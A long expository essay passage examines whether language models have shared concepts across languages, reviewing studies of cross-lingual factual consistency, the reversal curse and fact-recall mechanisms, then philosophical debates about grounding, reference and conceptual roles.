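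Consistency is different from accuracy. If a model is asked for the capital of Morocco and answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German, its answers are consistent but both wrong, since the capital is Rabat. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each language but gets a different 20% wrong in each, its answers are consistent on only 60% of the questions.

Matching mistakes are better evidence of shared knowledge than matching correct answers. A model can learn a correct answer separately from English and German texts, but those texts are less likely to contain the same error. GPT-3.5's answers matched across languages less often when its English answer was wrong than when it was right, so some of the matches probably came from learning the same fact separately in each language.

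Similarly, if GPT-3.5 gives different answers to an English question and its own German translation of that question, the mismatch is harder to attribute to the model not knowing that the two mean the same thing.

The model's output involved some random choice, so its answers could differ even when the researchers repeated a question word for word. The table therefore includes consistency for repeated questions:

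| Question | Correct in English | Consistency: question repeated | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of a company's headquarters | 78.2% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Writer's year of birth | 76.2% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| Olympic medallists, 100 metres | 55.4% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 83.8% |
| Olympic medallists, downhill skiing | 37.6% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 76.9% | 59.8% |
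| Atomic number from position in the periodic table | 37.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 70.0% |

A change of wording lowered consistency in every row, and for downhill skiing an English paraphrase did more damage than a translation into German.

Bad translations explain little of this. Native speakers found the translated questions mostly correct, though rather close to the English. Consistency was also low on four standard tests of language comprehension, and keeping only the best translations changed it by less than three percentage points. Replacing the model's translations with those supplied with the tests made the model less consistent in six of seven comparisons.

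The most relevant result for "7" and "seven" comes from sums written in words, such as "three hundred seventy-five plus twenty-three", which GPT-3.5 had to answer in digits. It got 99.4% right in English, but only 45.2% in German, 44.0% in Italian and 19.2% in Swedish. Yet it had translated both numbers correctly in 99.6% of the German sums and 81.0% of the Swedish ones. It could therefore translate English number words into German but often failed to add with them, much as later models could convert unfamiliar digits but not calculate with them. German puts the units before the tens ("three-and-twenty"), which may cause some errors, but Italian does not, and the model did no better in Italian.

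Ohmer and colleagues concluded that the model's understanding depended on the form of the question. The sums support this, but the facts about medallists are less convincing, because the model didn't know most of them and a guess can easily change with the wording. The scoring was also strict. If neither answer was on the list of correct ones, the two counted as consistent only if they were spelled identically, so "Dublin" in English and "Dublino" in Italian did not.

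Another of their analyses avoids both problems. They asked about writers and companies from five countries in each country's main language and in the other four. The model generally did better when the language matched the country. On Dutch writers, for example, it scored almost four points above its average when asked in Dutch. So what it knew depended partly on the language of the question.

### Facts recorded in one language

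More recent studies have concentrated on translation, so they don't show whether models have become more consistent across paraphrases. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) took Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For instance, only the German edition has an article about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. They produced 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other 11 languages. A model has to answer from memory.

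They used two scores. *Overall success* is how often a model is right in both the article's language and the question's language. The *transfer score* is how often it is right in the question's language, counting only the facts it gets right in the article's language. If a model gets 60 of 100 facts right in the article's language, and 39 of those 60 right in the question's language, its overall success is 39% and its transfer score is 65%.

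| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro scores come from an April 2025 blog post by Goldman and Shaham. Olmo and Gemma learned from text, with extra training on instructions. The other models also learned from images, but this probably matters little here, since a model would normally learn who dubs Brad Pitt from text.

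Transfer was much easier between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the lowest rate was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese, and the highest was 100%, from German to Indonesian, although only 16 questions came from German. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet and can spell a name the same way. Some of the transfer may therefore depend on shared tokens for names.

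The benchmark assumes that a model has learned a fact mainly in the one language with a Wikipedia article covering it. If the fact also appears in other languages in the model's training data, the scores overstate transfer.

The gap narrowed during 2025. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured an overall success rate of 50.9% for GPT-5, 12 points higher than GPT-4o scored in the original study. The rise in transfer score from Gemini 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro shows that newer models carry more of what they know into other languages, though they may also know more facts in the original language.

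Studies from 2026 that use different tests still find a gap. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, and found that their factual answers were "systematically unstable" across languages.

### When the fact is in the prompt

Models do far better when they can read a fact than when they have to remember it. Goldman and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 34.5% overall without help. Telling it to use its knowledge from other languages made almost no difference (35.3%). Naming the right language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. With the original text in the prompt and the question in another language, the model scored 94.3%.

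Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, ran a stricter test on eight models. They chose facts more recent than each model's reported training data and discarded any question the model could answer without help. The prompt contained two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, for instance one in Korean that included the fact and one in English that did not. The researchers asked the question in both languages.

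Five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, did about equally well in both languages. Three smaller models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse, each with 8 billion weights) gave the right answer 12 to 18 percentage points less often in English. The larger models therefore pass a test close to the one in which a researcher tells a model that room VII is empty and asks about room 7.

The results changed when the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one. The models then tended to follow the article in the language of the question. This doesn't show that the models had separate concepts for each language, because a reader with no other way to choose might also prefer a source in the questioner's language. But two people who ask the same question in different languages can get different answers without learning that the sources disagree.

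Current models also do somewhat worse when they read in another language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a reference answer. Scores averaged 0.077 lower in the other languages than in English. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English, 0.489, but also the largest drop.

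### The reversal curse

Even within one language, a model can fail to carry a fact over if the question reverses the order in which the model learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts about people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). The models could complete sentences like this one but could not say who had directed the film.

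Identity holds in both directions, so if Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Phosphorus is Hesperus. A model that has learned only to write "Phosphorus" after "Hesperus is" has learned a sequence of words, but not yet that the two names stand for one thing. Similarly, a model trained on a glossary that always puts the French word first might learn to translate *sept* into English but not "seven" into French.

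The way models learn explains much of the failure. Training on the sentence about Barrington adjusts the weights to make the word "director" more likely after her name. But her name comes before any mention of the film, so this training doesn't make her name more likely after the film's title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the curse partly to the training objective.

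The problem does not arise when the sentence is in the prompt, because the model doesn't need to have stored it. When the model is asked "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", an attention step can find the title earlier in the prompt and retrieve the name that goes with it. It makes little difference whether the title or the name comes first. A model can therefore use a statement of identity in its prompt in both directions, even if training on the same statement would have taught it only one.

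Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare however much text there is, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. To address this, they trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards with the same amount of computation.

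The problem should have little effect on "7" and "seven", since web text often links them in both orders. It is more likely to affect long Roman numerals and the names of little-known people. People have a milder version of it. Someone who has practised vocabulary only from French to English will be slower from English to French, and we would not usually conclude that they lack the concepts.

### Where recall can fail

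Patching experiments suggest that words from several languages can lead to the same state in a model's middle layers. Yet a model can recall a fact in Indonesian but not in German, perhaps because recall takes several steps and only some of them use the shared state.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, traced these steps in three text-only models, EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5. The models had to complete statements such as "Paris is the capital of". To find out where they retrieved the fact, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings for "Paris", which made the right answer less likely. They then restored one part of the original computation at a time and calculated

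effect = P(answer, with that part restored) − P(answer, with the noise alone)

In EuroLLM, restoring the feed-forward steps at the last token of the subject had a large effect in the early layers. This suggests that the model begins to add information about Paris soon after it processes the name. Restoring steps at the end of the prompt also had a large effect in the later layers, where the model selects the answer. mT5 gave similar results for the subject, but XGLM did not.

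They also copied the state at the end of an English prompt into a run in another language. This state works rather like an instruction which, in EuroLLM and XGLM, first contains the relation to look up, such as "is the capital of", and then also the language of the answer. The model can apply an instruction formed in one language to a subject in another, so its representation of the subject must be largely independent of language, although extracting the answer does depend on the language.

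Fierro and colleagues traced only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their results show how recall works but not why it fails. Still, the results suggest two places where recall could fail.

One possible obstacle is the subject's name. If a model starts adding facts to a name in its early layers, it has to recognise the name by then. An Indian name in Hebrew letters may not produce the right state until after the layers that would have supplied the fact. Nobody has shown this directly, but one experiment fits the idea. Piratla and colleagues put the names in translated questions from the ECLeKTic benchmark back into their original form, which recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost in translation. Rare spellings are not always a problem, though. A question about Pavagadh, a place that web pages mention by name in Hindi, English and Korean but not in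 the other languages tested, still got correct answers in almost every language.

The model may also retrieve the answer and then lose it when converting it into the output language. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the logit lens to recall and found the same late switch from English to the target language as in translation. The models it tested gave the right answer in the target language only about a fifth of the time. It proposes separate interventions for recall and translation failures. Piratla and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Mingyang Wang and colleagues, that also attributes wrong answers to errors in converting an English answer. A model could lose the answer this way whether or not its middle layers literally use English.

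*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall facts more accurately in every language when those facts appear often in the training text. But models also recall some facts that are rare in one language, mainly by transfer from another. A model can therefore share some facts between languages and learn others separately in each.

### Separate concepts or uneven access?

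These failures have two possible explanations. A model might have a separate concept, with its own store of facts, for each language's name for a thing, rather like Pierre with "London" and *Londres*. Or it might have one concept that some names evoke less reliably than others.

In the cloned-language experiments, separation was complete, because a fact learned in one clone of English did not help at all in the other. A transfer score of 77% suggests that knowledge is not completely separated by language, unless the model had read most of the facts in both languages. The effect of hints also suggests uneven access to knowledge rather than complete separation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language to draw on helped it answer more questions, even though the hint contained no information about the answer.

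Piratla and colleagues designed a test to distinguish the two explanations. If a model can't access a fact in Hebrew that it knows in Hindi, its Hebrew answers should centre on something else. If it can access the fact but is less sure of it, its Hebrew answers should vary more but still centre on the Hindi answer. Asking many times and combining the answers should therefore make the Hebrew and Hindi answers agree only in the second case.

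They represent lower confidence by shrinking the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and the nine wrong ones are equally likely. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 99% in Hindi and its scores are half as large in Hebrew, the probability in Hebrew is about 77%. A probability of 60% in Hindi falls to about 29% in Hebrew, although the right answer is still the most likely one. The gap between languages should therefore be small for facts the model is sure of in the original language.

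The results fit the second case. The researchers combined up to ten answers per question from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1. As they combined more answers, the results in different languages became more similar. On about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the combined answers in the original language and in the other languages were about as similar as two correct answers are. The languages also agreed more often on facts that the models answered with high confidence. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised overall success from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1, a text model trained further with reinforcement learning.

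The 90% figure probably overstates how well models carry facts between languages. It comes from averaging the answers in all 11 other languages, so a model could lack access to a fact in one of them with little effect on the average. A model can also guess close to the right answer without having access to the fact. One question asks when the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992), and the researchers assume that a model without access to the fact might guess any year from 1500 BC onwards. But a model that had only the information that it was a modern Indian organisation would guess within a few decades of 1992. Models may also be more confident about well-documented facts because their training text includes those facts in several languages.

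Training can change how much a model shares between languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models to give consistent answers in 12 languages. No method was best at everything. A form of reinforcement learning worked best when models had to recall facts in their own words, and models trained with it were less specialised by language internally. This is consistent with more sharing between languages, but it doesn't show whether the models had separate concepts for each language before the training.

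Facts recorded only in Indonesian could provide a better test. Suppose a model knows ten such facts about a temple. If it has separate concepts for the temple's Indonesian and German names, it should recall none of the ten in German, however often a researcher asks. If it has one concept that is easier to reach from some wordings than from others, it should recall some of the facts in German at once and more with repetition or hints. The researcher would have to make sure that none of the ten appeared in German in the training text, which is easiest with invented facts.

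Examining the model's internal states during the failures would also help. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a probe that would be a suitable first step. It checks in each language whether the information is present before the model produces its answer. If the information is present but the German answer is wrong, the model has failed to carry it through to the answer. If it is absent, the researcher could replace the internal state for the temple's German name with the one from an Indonesian prompt. A correct answer in German would then show that the fact is available in German but that the model had not retrieved it from the German name. If the model still failed in German but the same replacement worked in other Indonesian prompts, the fact would be tied to Indonesian, as the separate-concepts reading predicts.

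## Does a shared internal state amount to a concept?

Suppose a text-only model maps "seven" and *sept* to the same internal state, which determines what it writes about either. The model would pass the test of common cause, but some philosophers would still deny that it had a concept of seven. A concept has to be *of* something, and a state could link two words without standing for anything.

### Symbols that lead only to symbols

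The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known version of this objection in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. A reader who already knew another language might succeed by drawing on what they know about the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. But someone with no first language would keep moving from one definition to another without learning what any of the words meant. Harnad concluded that symbols need *grounding*, a connection with what they stand for that does not run only through other symbols.

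Some words can get this connection indirectly, through other words. Someone who has learned from experience what horses and stripes look like can recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". But Harnad thinks definitions can only pass on a connection that some words already have. He still held this view in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, where he wrote that it lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding".

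A text-only model is in the position of the reader with no first language. It might learn that *sept* means "seven", that seven is one more than six, and that six eggs make half a dozen, but it never comes across an egg.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) retell in *Meaning without reference in large language models* to answer it. The octopus eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. If it then had to pick out a coconut from several objects, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. Nor would knowing which words usually accompany "coconut", because the octopus does not know what those words refer to either.

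The octopus clearly lacks an ability that most people have. This shows that it lacks the concept of a coconut only if having the concept requires that ability, which is an assumption of the story.

### Linking names and reaching things

Neither argument denies that a model could link *sept* with "seven". The reader of the Chinese dictionary could notice that two words had the same definition, and treat them as synonyms, without knowing what either meant. Whether a system links two names and whether it has contact with what they name are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

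| | Links the names | Does not link them |
|---|---|---|
| Has contact with the things | A bilingual child who counts eggs in French and English | Pierre, who lives in London but does not know that it is Londres |
| Has only symbols | The arithmetic model that aligned two sets of numerals | The models that learned two clones of English without connecting them |

A model with a camera could still have Pierre's problem. A robot might use one program to count eggs and print "7", and another to count them and print "sept". Both programs would have contact with eggs, but the robot might have no way to match the two results. Grounding a model therefore would not guarantee that it linked its words for seven, and the patching experiments on French and English, which test for such links, cannot answer Harnad's objection about grounding.

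The arithmetic model also shows that a system can link two names even when they stand for something slightly different from what we mean by them. In Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment, sums wrapped round after 112, so 112 + 1 was 0. The model's two names for seven therefore stood for a position on a circle rather than for our seven, which belongs to an endless series.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

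Piantadosi and Hill respond to the octopus argument by arguing that reference does not determine meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine is possible. They can also reason about the king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, and conclude that he would live in a desirable part of the city.

Even when a word refers to things, those things may not explain its meaning. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, and some real stamps are only barcodes. According to Piantadosi and Hill, these are all stamps roughly because people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned part of the concept.

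Piantadosi and Hill hold a moderate conceptual-role theory, in which reference is one optional part of a concept's role. A text-only model might therefore have a concept of a coconut, though a poorer one than a person has. Piantadosi and Hill compare the model to people who knew about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O. Those people could not have identified water by its chemical composition, but the word "water" still meant something to them.

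Their theory also implies that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell what it means. They can't tell from its architecture, its training data or the fact that it predicts tokens. They argue that a model can learn the right relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Similarly, physicists can learn about gravity from a record of the moon's positions, because gravity determined those positions.

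AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions. This is good evidence that training a system to predict can lead it to recover hidden causes. But few people would say that AlphaFold has a concept of zinc, so recovering a hidden cause does not seem to be enough to have a concept.

A more direct objection is that a role does not fix its own interpretation. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss the word "and", which should be an easy case for conceptual-role theories because it does not name anything. Its role is that "A and B" is true when A and B are both true, and false otherwise. But an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with high voltage in place of truth and low voltage in place of falsehood. The pattern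 therefore expresses "and" only if A and B are already meaningful statements, and Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs are meaningful.

A larger network of roles rules out more interpretations. A circuit with one switch for "and" could represent many things, but far fewer things would fit everything a language model has learned about stamps, letters and payment. But in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be given any structure if we can choose which relations to count.

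The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who had earlier studied how closely the word vectors of different languages match, replies to Newman in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025). He argues that we are not free to choose the relations in a language model, because the model itself uses distances between vectors to draw inferences. This seems right about the relations in the model, but it leaves open which relations among things in the world should count, and that choice also affects what the model's states stand for.

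### Does seven need grounding as red does?

Colour words are a hard case for the view that text is enough for having concepts. A text-only model can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue, but tokens don't record colour, so the model has never received anything red. Someone could argue that its concept of red is missing the most important part.

Unlike colours, numbers can't be seen. We can see seven eggs or the numeral "7", but not the number itself. In 1884 Frege pointed out that the number of things in front of us depends on how we divide them up. The same pile of cards can be counted as one pack or as 52 cards, but its colour is the same either way.

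Some philosophers of mathematics go further and hold that a number is only a place in a structure. In 1965 Paul Benacerraf noted that mathematicians had defined the numbers as sets in incompatible ways, and that arithmetic worked equally well with each definition. He concluded that numbers are not sets or any other particular objects, and that all that matters about seven is how it relates to the other numbers.

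If Benacerraf is right, the example of the electrical circuit is much less persuasive for numbers. A state that related to the states for six, eight and the other numbers as seven relates to those numbers would have everything that makes something seven. This also explains what is wrong with the arithmetic model, whose numbers form a circle. But a pocket calculator has states that stand in many of the right relations, and most people would not say it has a concept. The relations between states may determine which number a state represents without determining whether the system has a concept of that number.

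People also use numbers to count. Someone who could do any sum but couldn't tell whether a box held seven eggs would be missing part of what we know about seven. A text-only model can't look into the box, but its input does contain things that can be counted, such as the names in a list or the lines of a poem, and text about them often includes the number. It can therefore learn to apply "seven" to groups of seven, but it can't learn to apply "red" to red things in this way because nothing in its input is red.

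Names in a list are only more symbols, as Harnad might reply, but a list of seven names has seven members whether or not anyone knows who they are. Infants also match sights with sounds by number, which suggests that number does not depend on any one sense. This makes "seven" a poor example for people who argue that text-only models cannot have concepts, and "red" a much better one. Text may still not be enough for a human concept of seven, which may build on the ability seen in infants.

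### Can a model borrow reference from its writers?

Most people can refer to many things they have never seen and could not recognise. Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still meant elm when he used it, because other people could tell the difference. Several philosophers think that language models can borrow the reference of words in the same way.

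Hattangadi and Schoubye describe an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a language model's words can refer to things. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so what Lucy says is false, but it is still about Peano, because she got his name from people who used it to refer to him. A model also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. On this view, its training text consists of words with a history of use, not just meaningless shapes, so the model's "seven" refers to seven because the writers' "seven" did.

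Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have a related theory, which requires no beliefs or intentions. They hold that a name refers to the main source of the information that a system associates with the name. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that this can pick out the wrong person. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if most of the information that a model associates with the name came from texts about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

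Borrowed reference is a good answer to the octopus argument. The octopus could refer to coconuts without recognising one, just as Putnam could refer to elms. But borrowed reference does not explain what "seven" and *sept* have in common inside a model. In the cloned-English experiments, both versions of a word came from text by the same writers, so both would have borrowed the same reference, but the models still failed to connect them.

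Søgaard objects that the theory would give meaning to almost any model. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have got its words from the same writers as a much better model. He also imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. Only the first has learned something useful about doors, but their words have the same history. These cases count against treating borrowed reference as understanding. They don't show that the words fail to refer, since Lucy can refer to Peano with a very poor grasp of who he was.

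### Intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye think that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention that language models lack. Kripke had similarly argued that someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark takes over the name without its reference, because they do not intend to use it as others did.

They argue that intentions determine meaning more generally. Suppose a piece of sports equipment is stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but Sita mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence, they claim, nothing would determine whether "bat" meant the animal or the sports equipment.

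The intention does not have to be conscious. Hattangadi and Schoubye think it is enough that Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and that one of them causes her to say "bat". Their claim is about which internal states cause an output, so it is easier to test than it might appear.

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot meet their condition for unconscious intentions because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. That is true of the token's embedding, but attention changes the vector in later layers. EuroLLM, for example, translated French *avocat* as "avocado" or "attorney" depending on its internal state. By Hattangadi and Schoubye's account, this is some evidence that models can have unconscious intentions.

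Hattangadi and Schoubye also give a more general argument, which does not depend on how models encode ambiguous words. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with exactly the same weights as a model trained on English. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to things that accompany meaning, not to meaning itself.

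The example does show that a model's weights alone cannot determine what its words refer to. Someone who believes in borrowed reference can accept this, because they think reference depends on the community. The example is also harder to construct for numbers. If the community used "seven" for eight and "eight" for seven but otherwise spoke as we do, its texts would contain different sums, and the model would learn different weights.

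Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have compared language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of a book is meaningful although the machine intended nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy is meaningful only because the machine leaves the text nearly unchanged, whereas a language model writes new sentences. Their reply is stronger for whole sentences than for single words, because a new sentence has no author whose intention it could preserve, but the word "seven" in it has been in use for centuries.

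### Language models and chatbots

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin took a position between these views, arguing that what a system can represent depends on its function. GPT-3's function was to continue texts, so it needed to represent only words. A medical chatbot's function is to diagnose patients, so it needs to represent things like rashes. It could do this even if it received only text, because it could adopt people's concept of a rash by accepting their corrections.

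Butlin therefore denies that pure language models have the concepts needed to understand human language, but allows that chatbots may have them. Many current systems have had further training to follow instructions or complete tasks, so his argument against GPT-3 may not apply to them.

Søgaard objects that a language model and a chatbot made from it could be identical. The language model might already be so good at conversation that further training to make it a chatbot changes none of its weights. On Butlin's view, the chatbot may still have concepts that the original model lacks. If people then copied both models, whether a copy had those concepts would depend only on which file it was copied from.

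Søgaard calls this absurd. It is certainly odd, but history matters in other cases. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. The more practical problem is that no experiment on the models could detect the difference, so no evidence from probes or patching would be relevant.

Butlin's explanation of what GPT-3 represents also works less well for arithmetic than for general knowledge. He suggested that GPT-3 could answer a question about the kings of England by representing which sentences are common, without representing any kings. But a model that correctly answers a sum absent from its training text cannot be relying on how common that sum is. It could be relying on rules for manipulating digits, so we would still have to look at how it reached the answer.

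Søgaard divides the debate into five positions and adds his own:

| Position | Who holds it, according to Søgaard | Do words get meaning from their relations to other words? | Do they refer to things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | Bender and Koller, Landgrebe and Smith | No | No |
| Only relations | Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No |
| Matching structure | Søgaard's earlier work | Yes | Yes, because the model's states are arranged like other representations of the world |
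| Borrowed reference | Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes, through the people who wrote the text |
| Chatbots only | Butlin | Yes | Only in systems that learn from conversations with people |
| Combined | Søgaard | Yes | Yes, through both matching structure and borrowed reference |

He thinks different words may need different explanations. A model could represent colours through their relations to one another, but names depend more on who used them and to whom they referred. On this view, number words seem closer to colours than to names, because their relations to one another identify them so well.

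Søgaard's main argument for matching structure is that researchers have translated words between languages without a dictionary, which should be impossible if models learn only how words relate to one another. But a match between English and French links words only with other words. Matches between language models and either image models or recordings of brain activity are better evidence. Even these connect one representation with another, so Søgaard calls the result *weak* reference, to distinguish it from reference to the world itself.

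### One feature for many descriptions

A concept should also play a certain role in the system that has it, such as connecting many descriptions of the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that features inside language models do this.

Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that also takes in images. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", to text in several languages and to pictures. It was most active only for the bridge itself, so it was not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers made it more active, the model turned almost every conversation to the bridge, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

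A feature for seven would need the same checks. For instance, if researchers compared sevens only with eights, they might mistake a feature that responded equally to every small odd number for one specific to seven.

Beckmann and Queloz describe forming such a feature as the most basic kind of understanding. It allows a model to learn facts that connect features, and sometimes a rule that explains many facts. They also acknowledge that the networks researchers use to find features can split one feature into several or pick up statistical patterns that the model does not use, so a convincing label is not enough to show that the model uses the feature. They conclude that models understand in a way very different from people, and that researchers should ask how models work instead of whether they understand.

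### Free recombination

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement in 1982, the *generality constraint*. If someone can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, they must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think that seven is prime and that nine is odd should be able to think that seven is odd and that nine is prime. They should be able to understand the last thought and work out that it is false.

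Features could make such combinations possible. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model may represent each feature as a direction, and that one vector can combine several directions. A description of the Matterhorn could activate features for tallness, symmetry and a peak, and each of these could combine with different features in a description of something else.

The experiments on Llama 2 provide some evidence of recombination. The model could use the same internal state for "book" both to translate the word and to define it. But the small models that could compare numbers within one notation often failed when the notations were mixed, so they fall short of Evans's requirement.

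Further training removed most of this weakness, and people also make mistakes when they compare numbers in different forms. It therefore seems better to treat the constraint as a matter of degree, at least when comparing models with real people.

### Human-like organisation

If concepts depend on their relations to one another, we can ask whether a model relates things as people do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, using 67 models trained only to predict the next token of text.

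The researchers gave each model a description and asked for the word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon", although in Frege's terms they differ in sense. The prompt first showed other descriptions paired with the matching words. With one such example, the largest Llama 3 model gave the exact word 79.5% of the time, and with 24 it did so 89.5% of the time.

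The researchers also tested whether the model was just copying labels from the prompt. They paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. With no other examples in the prompt, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other things, the model gave the right word more often.

Xu and colleagues then took the internal state for each description and calculated how similar it was to the states for the others. The pattern of similarities became stable as the number of examples grew. With 24 examples, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the pattern for 120. They compared these similarities with human judgments, and did the same for the older fastText vectors:

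| Comparison with people | Llama 3 | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two concepts are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the same odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Putting objects in the same categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would give 33% on the odd-one-out task, and the level of agreement among people set a ceiling of about 68%. The model did fairly well considering that it had only descriptions of the objects, while the people had seen pictures. Its states could also predict how people rated things on particular scales, such as the speed of animals. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales.

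The model did worst on the odd-one-out task when people had judged by colour or texture. Its internal states predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures, but explained less of the activity in early visual areas than a measure based on people's similarity judgments. Xu and colleagues compare these gaps to differences between blind and sighted people, since people blind from birth learn about colour mainly by inference.

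This is strong evidence that text can teach a model many of the relations that matter to people, as Piantadosi and Hill's theory requires. It does not answer Harnad, because a model could learn these relations from people whose words are grounded even if its own words are not. Xu and colleagues also point out that a model may not use the same representations when it writes ordinary text. Most of the concepts they studied were of concrete objects, so the similarities are only weak evidence about numbers.

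### Use outside language

People can combine a concept with abilities that don't involve words. Someone who wonders whether seven people will fit round a table might picture them sitting there. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks this kind of combination is central to human thinking. Concepts let people draw on separate systems for vision, movement, space and value in a single simulation.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to the philosopher Sarah Fisher and agrees that current chatbots do not think in this way. He believes this way of thinking helps people with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a situation. But he is less certain what models lack. A text-trained model that has learned how similar the colours are to one another might be able to use those similarities for something like a visual simulation.

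Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term with more than one possible definition, and he does not conclude that chatbots have no concepts. A broad definition could require working memory, control of attention and the ability to run simulations. A narrow one could require only that a representation combines freely with others, which would allow young children, some animals and some computer systems to have concepts. But having concepts in this narrow sense would not by itself give a system the powerful kind of reasoning that people have. Shea prefers to state which abilities a system has and what they explain.

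*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk posted online in January 2026, suggests a different way to decide which abilities matter. Psychologists could test machines with the methods they already use on infants, animals and people with brain injuries. According to the abstract, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. These patterns may reveal something essential to concepts that earlier research mostly overlooked.

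The posting does not name an author. The same abstract appears in the programme for a symposium on 27 November 2025 (Cambridge Language Sciences, 2025), and the order of the talks indicates that the speaker was Tim Rogers, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

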